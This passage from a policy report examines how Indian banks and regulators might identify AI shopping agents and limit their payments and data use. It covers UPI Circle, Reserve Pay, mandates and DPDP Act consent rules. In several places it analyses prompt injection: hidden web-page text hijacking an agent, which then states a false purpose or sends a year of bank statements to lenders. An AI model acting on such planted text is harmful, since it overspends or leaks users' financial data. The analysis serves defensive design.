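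Swaminathan's question is about both whether software made the payment and whether the customer intended it. Better technical identification could reveal whether software made it. A bank cannot observe the customer's intention, so it can at best compare the payment with what the customer specified beforehand.

He recommends that banks should be able to establish what an agent may do, enforce those limits, and give customers a way to monitor, restrict or revoke the agent's authority. Panda (2026) reported that in January he had urged banks to make sure customers understand what they are authorising. This is sensible advice, but a bank can follow it only if it knows that an agent is involved. Even then, an instruction such as "the usual household items" gives the bank little to enforce.

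### Shared credentials and delegated tokens

The technical proposals differ in how many of the four facts they establish.

| Method | User | Agent | User's authorisation | This act within the authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared PIN or password | Only that the caller knows the secret | No | No | No |
| Delegated token | Yes | Yes | Yes | In broad categories |
| Visa's signed requests | Partly | Yes | Indirectly | No |
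| Google's signed mandates | Yes | Yes | Yes | As far as the signed terms are precise |
| Agent registry | No | Yes, with a responsible owner | No | No |
| Verifiable credentials | Yes | Yes | If they include a grant of authority | As far as the grant is precise |

The simplest method is for the user to give the agent their password or PIN. The user can then stop the agent only by changing it. Companies do much the same with their own software. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared access keys and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities. The survey is by Gravitee, which sells software for managing such access, and it covers organisations rather than households. It still suggests that people share credentials when nothing more convenient is available.

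A delegated token avoids this. OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, lets a user grant an app limited access without sharing their password. In a version for agents, the agent sends an authorisation server both its own credential and the user's token. The server issues a new token that identifies the user and the agent separately, so the bank can see who is acting for whom. The server can also tie the token to a secret key held by the agent, so that someone who copies the token cannot use it without the key.

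Such tokens work well when one agent calls one service, but Otsuka and colleagues describe problems with longer chains. If the Pune agent hands the shopping to a second agent, which hands the payment to a third, each should receive less authority than the one before. No widely used token format lets the bank check this all the way back to the user. The services in the chain also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so a bank may not be able to tell whether "order groceries" is narrower than "manage household spending".

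Permissions can be too broad even without a chain. Many agents reach other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools. Once an agent has authenticated to an MCP server, it can generally use every tool there. If a bank put a spending-analysis tool and a payment tool on the same server, Swaminathan's example could happen as he described.

### Signed requests and signed mandates

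Visa and Google have each published a protocol for agents that shop. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, is mainly for merchants, who want to block malicious bots without turning away agents sent by real customers. Visa approves agents and lists their public keys in a directory. The agent signs each request with its private key, and the merchant checks the signature against the directory. The signature covers the merchant's web address, the time and whether the agent is browsing or paying, so a copied signature won't work at another merchant or much later. The agent can also send details that help the merchant recognise the customer.

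This identifies the agent well but would not have prevented the oil purchase, because it lets the shop check the agent without protecting the agent from manipulative text on the shop's page. It might even make matters worse, since a dishonest shop that can reliably recognise agents could show that text only to them.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), released in September 2025, records what the user approved. Google calls these records mandates, using the word more broadly than UPI does. If the user is present, the shop and then the user sign a list of the goods and the price. If the user will be absent, they sign a description of the purchase in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. A further record shows the payment network and the issuer bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. The first version concentrated on cards and left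 bank transfers such as UPI for later.

If the user had been present, this would probably have settled the oil case, because the user would have seen the brand and price before signing. If the user is absent, the protection depends on how precise the signed description is. A computer can check a purchase against "sunflower oil, one litre, under ₹200", but not against "the usual household items for under ₹2,000", so the expensive oil would pass under the second description. The signed record would still help in a dispute by showing whether the user gave a vague instruction or the agent ignored a clear one.

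### Registries and credentials for agents

A registry lists approved agents and who is responsible for each. Without one, a service has to rely on the agent's own description. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for example, has each agent publish a card with its name, skills and login requirements. The operator can sign the card, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party vouches for its contents. A registry run by a payment operator would be more reliable, and NPCI intends its Unified Agent Protocol to include registration.

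Registration happens once, but agents can change afterwards. A deployer can switch to another AI model or run thousands of copies under one registration. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model, a record of its behaviour, its cryptographic keys and a responsible human. If the deployer secretly replaces the model, the agent's behaviour should no longer match the record, and a service could detect this without relying on whoever certified the agent.

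This approach works best against deliberate deception. It would help less with ordinary mistakes, since the Pune agent was running its original model and behaving as usual when it bought the wrong oil. Fingerprinting may also be difficult when the deployer only rents access to the model and the developer keeps the model itself secret.

Verifiable credentials are signed digital statements that anyone can check, like the new Aadhaar one. An agent could carry a credential that names its deployer and another that describes its powers. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, argues for keeping these apart. A credential would state who the agent is, and a separate "delegation grant", signed by the user, would state what it may do, within what limits and until when. The check has the form

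Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → true or false

where C is the set of credentials, π the proof that the agent controls them, Δ the chain of grants from the user to the agent, P the rules of the organisation doing the checking, and S up-to-date information on whether anyone has revoked anything. The result is true only if every part passes.

The separation would let the Pune user cancel the agent's authority to borrow without affecting its identity or its grocery shopping. But the function can only test conditions that someone has written into the grants and rules, so it returns "true" for the expensive oil if the user never mentioned brands.

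### The SETU proposal

SETU (Semantic Electronic Trust Utility) is the most ambitious Indian proposal. IIT Madras, an engineering university, and the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government research body, published it in January 2026. It would connect Aadhaar, DigiLocker, UPI and Account Aggregator through a shared system for exchanging small proofs instead of whole documents. For example, a service that needed to know whether someone was over 18 would receive only that answer.

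Agents would have their own digital identifiers and operate through a protocol named Bharat MCP. An agent and a service would first authenticate each other and exchange signed proofs. A layer of software between them would check every request against machine-readable rules, including some drawn from the data protection act, and block any request that broke them. Each agent would also have a trust score that determined its permissions. Agents with low scores could only read information, while those with higher scores could also submit forms or make changes. A user could authorise an agent for one purpose and a fixed period, and the system would keep a record of each action.

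The design would cover the points where India's systems meet. IIT Madras and CDAC also plan for removing agents, with immediate containment of unsafe ones and a right of appeal. SETU is still a concept, and the white paper recommends limited pilots but reports no results.

Some of its assumptions are open to doubt. Reading data is not always safer than changing it. The Pune agent did harm by obtaining a year of bank statements and passing them on, without changing anything. The rule-checking layer would have to catch that, since it is supposed to check whether a request's purpose is legitimate, but the agent itself states that purpose. An agent taken over by instructions hidden on a web page can declare "loan comparison" and attach valid proofs.

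### The limits of credentials

SETU shares this weakness with every other method here. Otsuka and colleagues describe it as the mistaken belief that a correct cryptographic proof implies a correct action. An agent that an attacker controls still has its keys, its registration and its user's signed permission. Even secure hardware, which can prove that a computer is running the expected program, cannot help if the program is working normally but has read malicious text.

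The bank's remaining option is to ask the user. One existing method sends a request to the user's phone whenever an agent tries to act, and the agent gets its token only if the user approves. Otsuka and colleagues object that this method cannot keep up with the number of actions agents take. The objection is strong for a company with thousands of agents, but a household in Pune makes perhaps a dozen purchases a week. The greater danger for the household is that the user starts approving requests without reading them.

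Asking only about unusual or costly actions would reduce that danger. In its directions, RBI similarly invites banks to explore using DigiLocker to notify customers of high-risk payments and have them confirm. For agents, DigiLocker would have the advantage of being separate from the payment app. But the Pune agent might also have access to the user's DigiLocker, because lenders want documents from it. The confirmation would therefore have to require something the agent cannot supply, such as the user's face.

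Strict identification can also reduce oversight. Otsuka and colleagues warn that when companies block agents without approved credentials, employees move them to unofficial channels that nobody monitors. The same could happen on UPI. If registration is slow or expensive, small deployers may ask users for their PINs instead, and their agents will look like ordinary customers to the bank.

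## Giving an agent limited authority to pay

UPI users can let software pay for them without sharing their PIN. The user approves an arrangement once, and later payments within its limits go through without a PIN. UPI Circle lets another person spend from the user's account up to a monthly limit, and since October 2025 it has let certain software do the same. Reserve Pay sets money aside for one merchant, and a recurring mandate lets a merchant collect payments on a schedule.

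### UPI Circle

NPCI designed UPI Circle for people who rely on cash because they don't manage money through their own account. NPCI's circular *Introduction of “UPI Circle”* (August 2024) lets an account holder (the primary user) share payment access with up to five trusted people (secondary users). A secondary user can accept access from only one primary user.

Under partial delegation, the secondary user starts a payment and the primary user completes it with a PIN, so the ordinary UPI limits apply. Under full delegation, the secondary user completes the payment alone, up to ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 a month. Both types of delegation have a ₹5,000 limit for the first 24 hours after linking.

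Several safeguards only make sense for people. The secondary user must unlock the app with a passcode, fingerprint or face. The primary user must pick the secondary user from the phone's contact list and cannot type a number, presumably so that a fraudster cannot dictate one by phone.

NPCI marks UPI Circle payments with a distinct code and sends the banks a file identifying the secondary user, so an issuer bank can tell a delegated payment from one the account holder made. This safeguard, too, would work just as well for software.

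Full delegation reached users slowly. According to FinTech BizNews' *BHIM Goes Live With UPI Circle Full Delegation* (2025), BHIM, a UPI app run by an NPCI subsidiary, introduced it on 25 November 2025. The law firm AMLEGALS describes new identity checks for full delegation, which should let a bank trace a suspicious payment to a particular person.

### Circular 201-B

On 8 October 2025, NPCI opened UPI Circle to connected devices and software through circular 201-B. The law firm Khaitan & Co regards the circular as the basis for payments by AI agents on UPI. Dubey's *UPI on Internet of Things* lists smart watches, televisions and "artificial intelligence-based software profiles" among the things that could qualify. A software profile is, in effect, the user's account with a program.

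If the Pune agent qualified, it would work as follows:

1. A bank that supports the agent's software checks its security, and NPCI approves it.
2. The user registers with the software and confirms a mobile number with a one-time password. The software's bank records an ID for the device or profile.
3. The user's own UPI app shows the software, and the user approves the link with two-factor authentication. The two devices must be close together.
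4. For the first 24 hours the agent can spend ₹5,000 in total. After that it can spend up to ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 a month, or less if the user sets lower limits.
5. The agent picks the groceries and sends a payment request. The software's bank and the issuer bank both check the ID, and the issuer bank debits the account.
6. The payment appears in the user's UPI app, where the user can change the limits or unlink the agent.

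A user can link up to five devices or software profiles, which can pay only merchants within India. This rules out the simplest theft, a transfer to a thief's personal account, but a thief can still pose as a merchant.

A link expires after six months without use, according to Dubey, and participants can withdraw it immediately if they suspect tampering. The six-month rule ends the link of an agent that has stopped working, but not of one that the user has forgotten about and that still orders rice every week.

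Some of the requirements are hard to apply to AI agents. It is unclear what physical closeness means for a program running in a data centre, though the phone or laptop the user logs in on may meet the requirement. Dubey also reports that banks may enable only paid software profiles, which seems to exclude free chatbot accounts. Both lawyers point out that NPCI has not explained which devices it will approve, so a deployer cannot know whether its agent qualifies. Khaitan & Co adds that NPCI is starting with a small group of users.

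The circular partly answers Swaminathan's question about telling customers and agents apart. The issuer bank checks the device and user IDs before each debit, so it knows the payment came through a linked device or profile. The IDs don't show which goods the user wanted, and presumably wouldn't reveal a switch to another AI model.

### Reserve Pay

Reserve Pay was originally called Single Block Multiple Debits. According to *NPCI Circulars*, an AI-generated index, NPCI told banks and apps in July 2024 to support it by the end of November. Stock trading uses a similar arrangement, in which an investor's money stays in the bank until the trade goes through.

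Suppose the Pune user reserves ₹5,000 for an online grocer. The user approves this reservation, called a block, once, and the bank sets the money aside in the user's account. Whenever the agent places an order, the grocer collects the price from the block without the user entering a PIN again. The user can change or cancel the block. The bank must notify the user when the user creates or changes the block, when the grocer takes money from it, and when it ends.

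NPCI set the current limits on 8 October 2025, the same day as circular 201-B. A block can hold up to ₹10,000 for up to 90 days, and a customer can have only one active block per merchant. Lawrbit's *What's New in UPI* gives the same amount and period.

Under UPI Circle, the agent's software sends the payment request, so the bank checks the software's ID. With Reserve Pay, the grocer collects from money the customer has already reserved, and the bank does not need to know that an agent placed the order.

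According to *NPCI Circulars*, a customer can reserve not only savings but also part of an overdraft, a RuPay credit card limit or a credit line agreed in advance. Infinity Compliance's *India must lead agentic payment regulation*, an interview with Rahul Kothari of the payment company Razorpay, describes the same options. An agent could therefore put its user in debt without the user making a new decision to borrow.

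### Recurring mandates

A recurring mandate, called UPI AutoPay on UPI, lets a merchant collect a series of payments. RBI's April directions, *Digital Payments* (2026), unified the rules for cards, prepaid instruments and UPI. The customer authenticates when registering the mandate and again for the first payment, though the bank may combine the two. Later payments of up to ₹15,000 each need no authentication. The limit is ₹1 lakh (₹100,000) for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills.

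A mandate may be for a fixed or variable amount. If the amount varies, the bank must let the customer set a maximum for each payment. Every mandate needs an end date, and the customer can withdraw the mandate at any time.

At least 24 hours before each debit, the bank must notify the customer of the merchant, the amount and the time. The customer can then authenticate and refuse that payment or cancel the mandate. If the customer does neither, the payment goes ahead.

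This could suit the parent's medicines, because the pharmacy stays the same and the amount changes little. The notice would give the user a day to stop the payment, but RBI doesn't require it to name the goods. A message about ₹640 for the usual pharmacy would look normal even if the order included the tablet the doctor had stopped.

Mandates are less suitable for urgent purchases because they require a day's notice. *NPCI Circulars* also lists permitted hours for AutoPay debits (before 10 a.m., from 1 to 5 p.m. and after 9.30 p.m.), so an agent could not use AutoPay to buy something in a flash sale at noon.

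RBI does not limit the monthly total of mandate payments or the number of mandates. It also exempts these payments from any other limits the customer has set. If the Pune user cut their daily UPI limit to ₹3,000, a ₹9,000 mandate debit would still go through. NPCI has told banks not to count AutoPay debits towards the ordinary UPI limits.

### The Pune user's greatest exposure

Exposure here means the most that could leave the account in one month without a new approval. The table assumes that the account or credit line holds enough money and that the user ignores every notice.

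| Arrangement | What the limit applies to | Limit | Greatest exposure in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPI Circle, one agent | Each device or software profile | ₹5,000 per payment, ₹15,000 a month | ₹15,000 |
| UPI Circle, five agents | Each profile, with five per user | The same for each | ₹75,000 |
| Reserve Pay, one shop | Each merchant | ₹10,000 for up to 90 days | ₹10,000 |
| Reserve Pay, six shops | Each merchant | The same for each | ₹60,000 |
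| One weekly mandate, no lower maximum | Each debit | ₹15,000 | ₹75,000 if the month has five debits |
| One weekly mandate, user's maximum of ₹2,000 | Each debit | ₹2,000 | ₹10,000 if the month has five debits |

For a combination, the total is

E = 15,000a + 10,000m + Σ(nᵢ × cᵢ)

where a is the number of linked agents (at most five), m is the number of merchants with a full block, and mandate i allows nᵢ debits in the month of at most cᵢ rupees each.

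Suppose the user links one agent through UPI Circle, reserves the full amount at six shops and gives one merchant a weekly mandate without setting a lower maximum. The user's exposure is ₹15,000 through UPI Circle, ₹60,000 in reserved funds and ₹75,000 under the mandate, or ₹150,000 in total. Linking five agents raises the total to ₹210,000. The user meant to spend at most ₹10,000 on groceries, even in a month with five weekly shopping trips.

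Few households would choose those settings. A user who reserved ₹8,000 at one grocer and gave the pharmacy a monthly mandate of up to ₹1,000 would risk only ₹9,000. But users have to work out this total themselves, because none of these limits covers all three arrangements together.

If NPCI counts by calendar month, an agent could also spend twice the monthly limit within days. An agent linked on 29 October, for example, could spend ₹15,000 by the end of 31 October and another ₹15,000 on 1 November. A monthly limit also doesn't match the user's instruction of ₹2,000 *a week*. Even with a limit of ₹8,000 a month, an agent past its first day could spend it all in two payments.

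These figures hold only if the agent does not have both the user's PIN and phone, because with them it could approve new blocks and mandates itself.

### What companies have tried

Razorpay (2025) announced a pilot with NPCI and OpenAI on 9 October 2025, the day after NPCI issued the two circulars. Users could buy groceries from BigBasket, an online grocer, inside ChatGPT, with Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank as banking partners. In Razorpay's example, a user asks for the ingredients of a Thai curry for four. The agent searches BigBasket's catalogue and shows options. After "a single confirmation" from the user, it places the order and pays.

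In a separate post, Razorpay described users approving spending limits in advance so that they don't have to authenticate constantly. The two accounts are compatible if the user first approves a limit and later confirms each order in the chat without a PIN. The user would then still see the goods and the price before paying. The joint announcement describes agents that complete purchases on their own as a future possibility, so the pilot did not show how well agents would do this.

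The pilot was meant to build on both UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, but only Reserve Pay appears to be ready. Razorpay's product page, *Agentic Payments Suite*, lists Reserve Pay as live and UPI Circle as "coming soon". Payments inside chatbots are still in beta. Razorpay has since extended the service to Anthropic's tools and built connectors for Google Gemini, according to Infinity Compliance.

Pine Labs, another payment company, went further on 11 June 2026, when it launched the Pine Labs Payment Protocol (P3P). The user approves a mandate once and the agent then pays without further approval, according to the company's announcement, carried in FinTech BizNews' *Pine Labs Launches P3P* (2026). P3P relies on Reserve Pay and on one-time mandates, which hold money until a certain event occurs. A service called Grantex checks the agent's identity and spending limits and keeps a record of each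 payment.

The first live user was Gullak, an app for saving in gold. A customer might tell the app to buy ₹500 of gold if the price falls below ₹16,000 a gram, and approve one UPI mandate. Gullak's agent waits for the price, buys the gold and sends a confirmation. The electronics chain Vijay Sales was testing a similar idea for customers waiting for a discount.

With P3P, the customer is not involved when the payment is made. But in the gold example the customer has already chosen the seller, product, amount and price, so the agent has little left to decide. The instruction is much closer to an ordinary mandate than to "restock the usual household items". Gullak also sells the gold as well as running the agent. If its price data were wrong, the issuer bank would still see a valid mandate for ₹500, because the bank checks the payment and not the gold price.

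Mastercard demonstrated a card payment by an AI agent at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Biometric Update's *Mastercard brings agentic commerce vision to India* reported purchases with Axis Bank and RBL Bank cards, with tokens replacing the card numbers. According to AI News' *Mastercard’s AI payment demo points to agent-led commerce* (2026), the agent searched for a product and paid with stored card details without the user opening an app. The agent's authority to pay therefore came earlier, when the user stored the card and allowed the agent to use it.

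This was a controlled demonstration. Parameter reported that the cards and payment systems were real but the merchants' side was simulated, and that a public launch needed regulatory approval. Visa is developing a similar service for India.

None of these companies has published figures on wrong purchases or complaints. The trials show that software can complete a payment in India, but they give little evidence about how well it chooses what to buy.

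### The Unified Agent Protocol

Each of these services has its own way of connecting agents, banks and shops. NPCI's planned Unified Agent Protocol (UAP) would give them a common one. Almost everything known about it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

*India Plans AI-Powered UPI Payments Framework Through Unified Agent Protocol* (Outlook Business, July 2026), relaying a Business Standard report, described a system for registering agents, verifying them and authorising them to pay. The agents could come from merchants' apps, payment companies or assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. NPCI would check that a payment request was genuine but would not see what the agent was buying.

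On 1 September, Reuters reported further details from three unnamed sources, in a story carried by Deccan Chronicle as *India Preparing Framework to Allow AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*. The sources said the protocol would build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, and would include identity checks and audit trails as well as the user's own rules and spending limits. Agents would probably start by buying groceries. Later, they might shop for discounts or invest when a price reached a certain level.

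The sources also expected NPCI to reconsider Reserve Pay's limit of ₹10,000 for 90 days and to include a framework for liability, but gave no details of the framework. A higher limit would allow larger purchases, but the added exposure would multiply with the number of merchants. With a hypothetical ₹25,000 in each block, the blocks for the six shops would total ₹150,000.

NPCI was due to launch the protocol on 10 September at the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai. Late the evening before, the payments industry learned that the launch would not go ahead, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). The newspaper's five sources, who knew of the decision, said the protocol needed RBI's clearance. Two of them expected NPCI to work on the remaining concerns for a few months before seeking approval again.

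The concerns were protecting users, working out who might be liable when agents "go rogue", and setting standards for a technology that is still changing. One of the five also wanted enforceable guidelines for the industry, because the existing ones assume human users. Neither RBI nor NPCI had explained the hold publicly, so it is not known whether RBI objected to something specific in the design or wanted more time. By early December 2026 the protocol had not launched.

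NPCI has put less on record. Its circulars on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, along with circular 201-B, remain in force during the hold. In the October 2025 announcement, NPCI executive Sohini Rajola supported letting user-authorised agents initiate secure payments. But NPCI did not answer Reuters or Business Standard about the protocol, and in early September Kanchwala's *India May Soon Let AI Agents Make UPI Payments Without Manual Approval* noted that NPCI had not formally confirmed the plan. Business Standard also reports that NPCI is developing a RuPay Agentic Protocol for its own card network, but does not explain how it would work.

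If the reports are accurate, the protocol would identify the Pune agent and stop it from exceeding its limits. It would do less about the cooking oil, because the rules Reuters describes cover when and how much an agent pays, and NPCI would not see the goods. NPCI's audit trail could show that the agent paid a certain shop ₹380 on Tuesday, but someone would need the shop's or the deployer's records to learn which oil it bought.

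### Caps or approval of each payment

A cap is useful mainly because a bank can enforce it without understanding the purchase. If an attacker takes over an agent linked through UPI Circle, the bank will block payments beyond ₹15,000 a month even if nobody notices the attack. The ₹5,000 limit per payment adds less protection, since an agent could split a ₹12,000 bill into three payments if the shop agreed.

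Caps don't help with small, recurring mistakes. Suppose that every week the Pune agent buys oil that costs ₹150 more than the usual brand. That adds up to ₹7,800 over a year, but spending never comes close to the limit in any month. If the same fault affects 100,000 users, together they lose ₹1.5 crore a week, even though every payment stays within its cap.

A spending cap also doesn't stop an agent from misreading an instruction and making the wrong purchase within the limit. The Daily Brief's newsletter article *When AI starts spending your money* gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks for a "reasonably timed" morning flight for under ₹10,000 and gets one for ₹9,550 that leaves at 4.45 a.m.

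The Daily Brief also raises a concern about how agents choose merchants. A deployer decides which shops its agent can reach, and some shops may pay to be included. The agent might then recommend a ₹9,000 product when an equally good one costs ₹8,500 elsewhere. Even without such payments, agents may favour large marketplaces because their prices and stock lists are easier for software to read. The newsletter cites a Visa study in which only 15% of merchants had catalogues that agents could easily find and interpret. The concern is plausible, but the article offers no evidence that agents in India steer purchases this way.

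Reserve Pay limits that choice because each block works at only one merchant. Hidden instructions on a web page could not send the money to another shop, but they could still make the agent buy an expensive product at the intended one. An agent that can spend only where the user has reserved money also has less reason to look for a better price elsewhere, and a merchant holding a ₹10,000 block has less reason to offer one. UPI Circle lets the agent compare shops but protects the user less against a bad one.

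A user who approves each payment could catch all of these mistakes, if shown the right information. UPI apps must show the payee's name as the bank records it, which helps users spot a fake shop. But a user who sees only "₹380 to the grocer" cannot tell that the agent chose the wrong oil. A confirmation in the chat, as in the Razorpay pilot, can show the brand. However, the agent prepares those details, and may describe the purchase wrongly if a web page has misled it. The best confirmation would show the goods as the shop recorded them, on a screen the agent does not control.

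It also takes time and attention. Seth suggests that older people and busy professionals would benefit most from handing over routine purchases, but they would gain much less if they had to check each one.

In November 2026, RBI proposed letting customers nominate a trusted adult who would have to approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). The bank would cancel the transfer if that person did not respond within an hour. The proposal excludes UPI transfers, payments to merchants and recurring mandates, so it would not apply to any of the arrangements described here.

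For household shopping, combining caps with approvals makes more sense than using either alone. The Pune user could reserve a modest amount at the usual grocer and let the agent restock familiar items without asking. The agent would have to ask before using a new shop, buying an unfamiliar brand or changing the medicines in any way. UPI can already enforce part of this, because a payment not covered by the reserved amount needs a separate approval. But a bank cannot tell a familiar brand from a new one, so the shop or the deployer would have to enforce the rest.

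## Obtaining consent for an agent to use personal and financial data

Spending limits do not protect personal data. The Pune agent sent a year of bank statements to four lenders without spending any money, and nobody can undo that disclosure the way a bank might reverse a payment. Indian law relies mainly on the person's consent to protect data. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 will govern consent for almost all digital personal data, but its consent provisions do not take effect until May 2027. RBI's directions on account aggregators, which cover only financial data, already apply.

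### What is in force in December 2026

The government is bringing *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* into force in three stages (India Code, 2023). The detailed rules, the *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*, follow the same timetable (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2025).

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions; the Data Protection Board as an institution; the bar on civil suits over matters within the Board's powers |
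| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers |
| 13 May 2027 | Duties on notice, consent, withdrawal, security and erasure; people's rights over their data; most penalties; the use of consent managers |

In December 2026, a deployer does not yet have to meet the act's test for consent. Section 43A of the older Information Technology Act still requires a company to pay compensation if its negligent security for sensitive personal data causes a loss. Policy Circle considers the accompanying 2011 rules outdated.

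The transition favours deployers that sign up users early. If someone consented before the act's duties began, the deployer must send a notice as soon as reasonably practicable, but it may keep using the data until the person withdraws consent. In 2028, a deployer could still be relying on a vague consent that the Pune user gave in December 2026.

### The test for valid consent

Under India's Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act 2023, the data principal is the person the data are about, and the data fiduciary is the body that decides why and how to process them. Consent must be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous with a clear affirmative action". According to Taxmann's *Lawful Processing and Consent under DPDP Act 2023* (2026), consent that lacks any of these five qualities is invalid.

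Consent also covers only the data the fiduciary needs for its stated purpose. In the act's example, a telemedicine app asks for health details and the user's phone contacts, and the user agrees to both. The consent doesn't extend to the contacts, because the app can provide telemedicine without them. An agent that requests access to "all your accounts" at sign-up would likewise get valid consent only for the accounts its task requires.

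The fiduciary must give the person a notice with or before the request for consent. The notice must make sense on its own, list the data item by item and describe the specific service. It must also explain how to withdraw consent, exercise other rights and complain to the Board. People can ask for it in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution. In a dispute, the fiduciary must prove that it gave the notice and that the person consented.

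Withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it. If the Pune user shared data by typing one sentence to the agent, one sentence should be enough to stop the sharing. The fiduciary must then stop processing the data within a reasonable time and normally erase it, though any processing before the withdrawal remains lawful.

The rules require a fiduciary to keep a user's data and the processing logs for at least a year, even if the user deletes the account, so that the government can ask for them. The logs would help establish what an agent did, but all four lenders would also have to keep the Pune user's statements for at least as long.

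Very large online shops must erase a customer's data after three years without contact. The rules are written for customers who make contact themselves, for example by logging in, and do not mention software that logs in for them. If an agent logs in every week to check prices, the shop might never have to erase the data of a customer who has forgotten the account.

### Uses that need no consent

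The act permits the use of data without consent for some purposes, including medical emergencies, legal obligations, certain employment purposes and many state functions. The exception most relevant to agents applies when someone voluntarily provides data for a purpose and has not objected to its use. In the act's example, a woman messages a real estate broker for help finding a flat to rent. The broker may use her details to find flats and tell her about them until she says she no longer needs help.

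"Find me a cheaper loan" is almost the same request as the one the client makes to the broker in the example. A deployer could plausibly rely on this exception to use whatever the user typed to produce a list of loans. Sending bank statements to lenders would be much harder to justify, because the broker reports back to the client and doesn't pass her file to landlords. The Pune user also never handed over the statements, since the agent fetched them.

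The exception is also unclear about whether a notice is required. It applies to a "specified purpose", which the act defines as the purpose in the fiduciary's notice, but neither of the examples mentions a notice, so a careful deployer would send one to be safe.

### Who is the fiduciary?

A data processor handles personal data on behalf of a fiduciary, which may use a processor only under a valid contract. The act places nearly all its duties on the fiduciary, which is responsible for its processors' work whatever the contract says.

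| Party | Most likely role | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Data principal | Nothing, as long as the use is personal or domestic |
| Deployer | Fiduciary | Running the agent entirely on another company's instructions |
| Foreign model developer | Processor for the deployer | Using the conversations for its own purposes, such as training |
| Each lender | Fiduciary | Nothing in this example |

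The deployer is better treated as a fiduciary than as a processor, even if it argues that the user chose the purpose and it merely supplied a tool. The act's definition of a fiduciary includes anyone who decides the purpose and means "in conjunction with other persons". The Pune user set the goal, but the deployer decided which lenders the agent could contact, which records it could fetch and how long to keep them. Treating the deployer as a processor would also leave nobody responsible, because the act does not apply to individuals who process data for personal or domestic purposes.

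The argument fails if there is no deployer. A user who runs free software and an AI model on a home computer is an individual processing data for a domestic purpose, so the act covers only the lenders the agent deals with.

The developer's role depends on what it does with the conversations. If it runs the model only on the deployer's instructions, the deployer is responsible for how the data is used. If it keeps the bank statements to train its next model, it is using the data for its own purpose and needs its own legal basis. The government's AI guidelines leave open how purpose limits should apply to modern AI systems, as Gateway House's *DPI for AI and AI for DPI* (2026) points out.

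A developer based outside India is not exempt. Transferring data abroad is lawful by default, but the government may place restrictions on transfers to particular countries or set conditions on making the data available to foreign states.

The government can also designate a company as a significant data fiduciary, based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of the data it handles. The company must then appoint a data protection officer in India and an independent auditor, and carry out an impact assessment and an audit every year. It must also check that its algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights over their data. The government may require it to keep certain data in India, which would be difficult for a deployer that sends every request to a model abroad. These duties do not apply before May 2027.

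### Penalties without compensation

The ₹250 crore maximum fine applies to poor security. A company that relies on invalid consent or gives no notice faces at most ₹50 crore, and only if the Board considers the violation significant. The Pune agent's oversharing could count as a security failure too, because the act's definition of a personal data breach includes unauthorised processing that compromises confidentiality. In that case the deployer would also have to inform the user and the Board.

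The government keeps the fines, and the act gives the Board no power to compensate the person harmed. The act also stops civil courts from hearing matters within the Board's powers. It repeals section 43A in May 2027, so the Pune user loses an existing right to compensation on the day the new duties begin. The Board may send a dispute to mediation or accept a company's voluntary undertaking, and either could in principle lead to a payment, but the user cannot insist on one.

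### Consent managers

A consent manager is a company, registered with the Board, that lets people give, review and withdraw consent across many services. Privacy Laws & Business' *India's Consent Manager Framework* calls the mechanism "genuinely novel". *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) explains that an Indian consent manager owes its duties to the individual, unlike the consent tools on European websites, which work for the site's owner.

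Applications have been open since 13 November 2026 to Indian companies with a net worth of at least ₹2 crore. Applications go to the Board, but the ministry named no Board members when it announced the portal on 14 November.

A consent manager must keep a record of each consent, refusal and withdrawal for at least seven years and let the user download it. It must avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want the data, and it must not subcontract its duties. It must not be able to read the data that pass through its platform.

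That last condition rules out the Pune agent, which must read financial data to compare loans. A deployer could work alongside a consent manager, for example by reminding the user that three old consents are still active. That would partly address Policy Circle's complaint that people have nowhere to track and revoke permissions across India's systems.

Account aggregators already do much of this consent work for financial data under RBI's supervision. In one example from the ministry's rules, a customer tells one bank to send a statement to another, which is almost exactly an account aggregator request. LiveLaw's *One Function, Two Rulebooks* (2026) describes the result as two separate sets of controls on access to the same data.

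### An Account Aggregator request

Suppose one of the four lenders wants to assess the Pune user for a loan. It sends a request to an account aggregator, which asks the user to approve a consent artefact. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) prescribes the artefact's contents in its November directions on account aggregators.

| Field | In this request |
|---|---|
| Customer's identity | The Pune user |
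| Information requested | Statements for one savings account, past 12 months |
| Purpose | Assessing a loan application |
| Recipients | The lender |
| Notification address | Where to send a notice each time someone uses the artefact |
| Dates and signature | Creation and expiry dates, signed by the account aggregator |

Sahamati, the industry body for Account Aggregator, sets upper limits for common kinds of data request. For a loan assessment, the lender may fetch up to 14 months of data once and keep it for a month, and the consent lasts at most a month, according to Sahamati's *Fair Use Explained Building Responsible Lending Journeys on the Account Aggregator Framework* (2026). Monitoring the borrower's account after the loan starts requires a separate consent. From May 2027, the one-month limit on keeping data will be hard to reconcile with the ministry's one-year retention rule.

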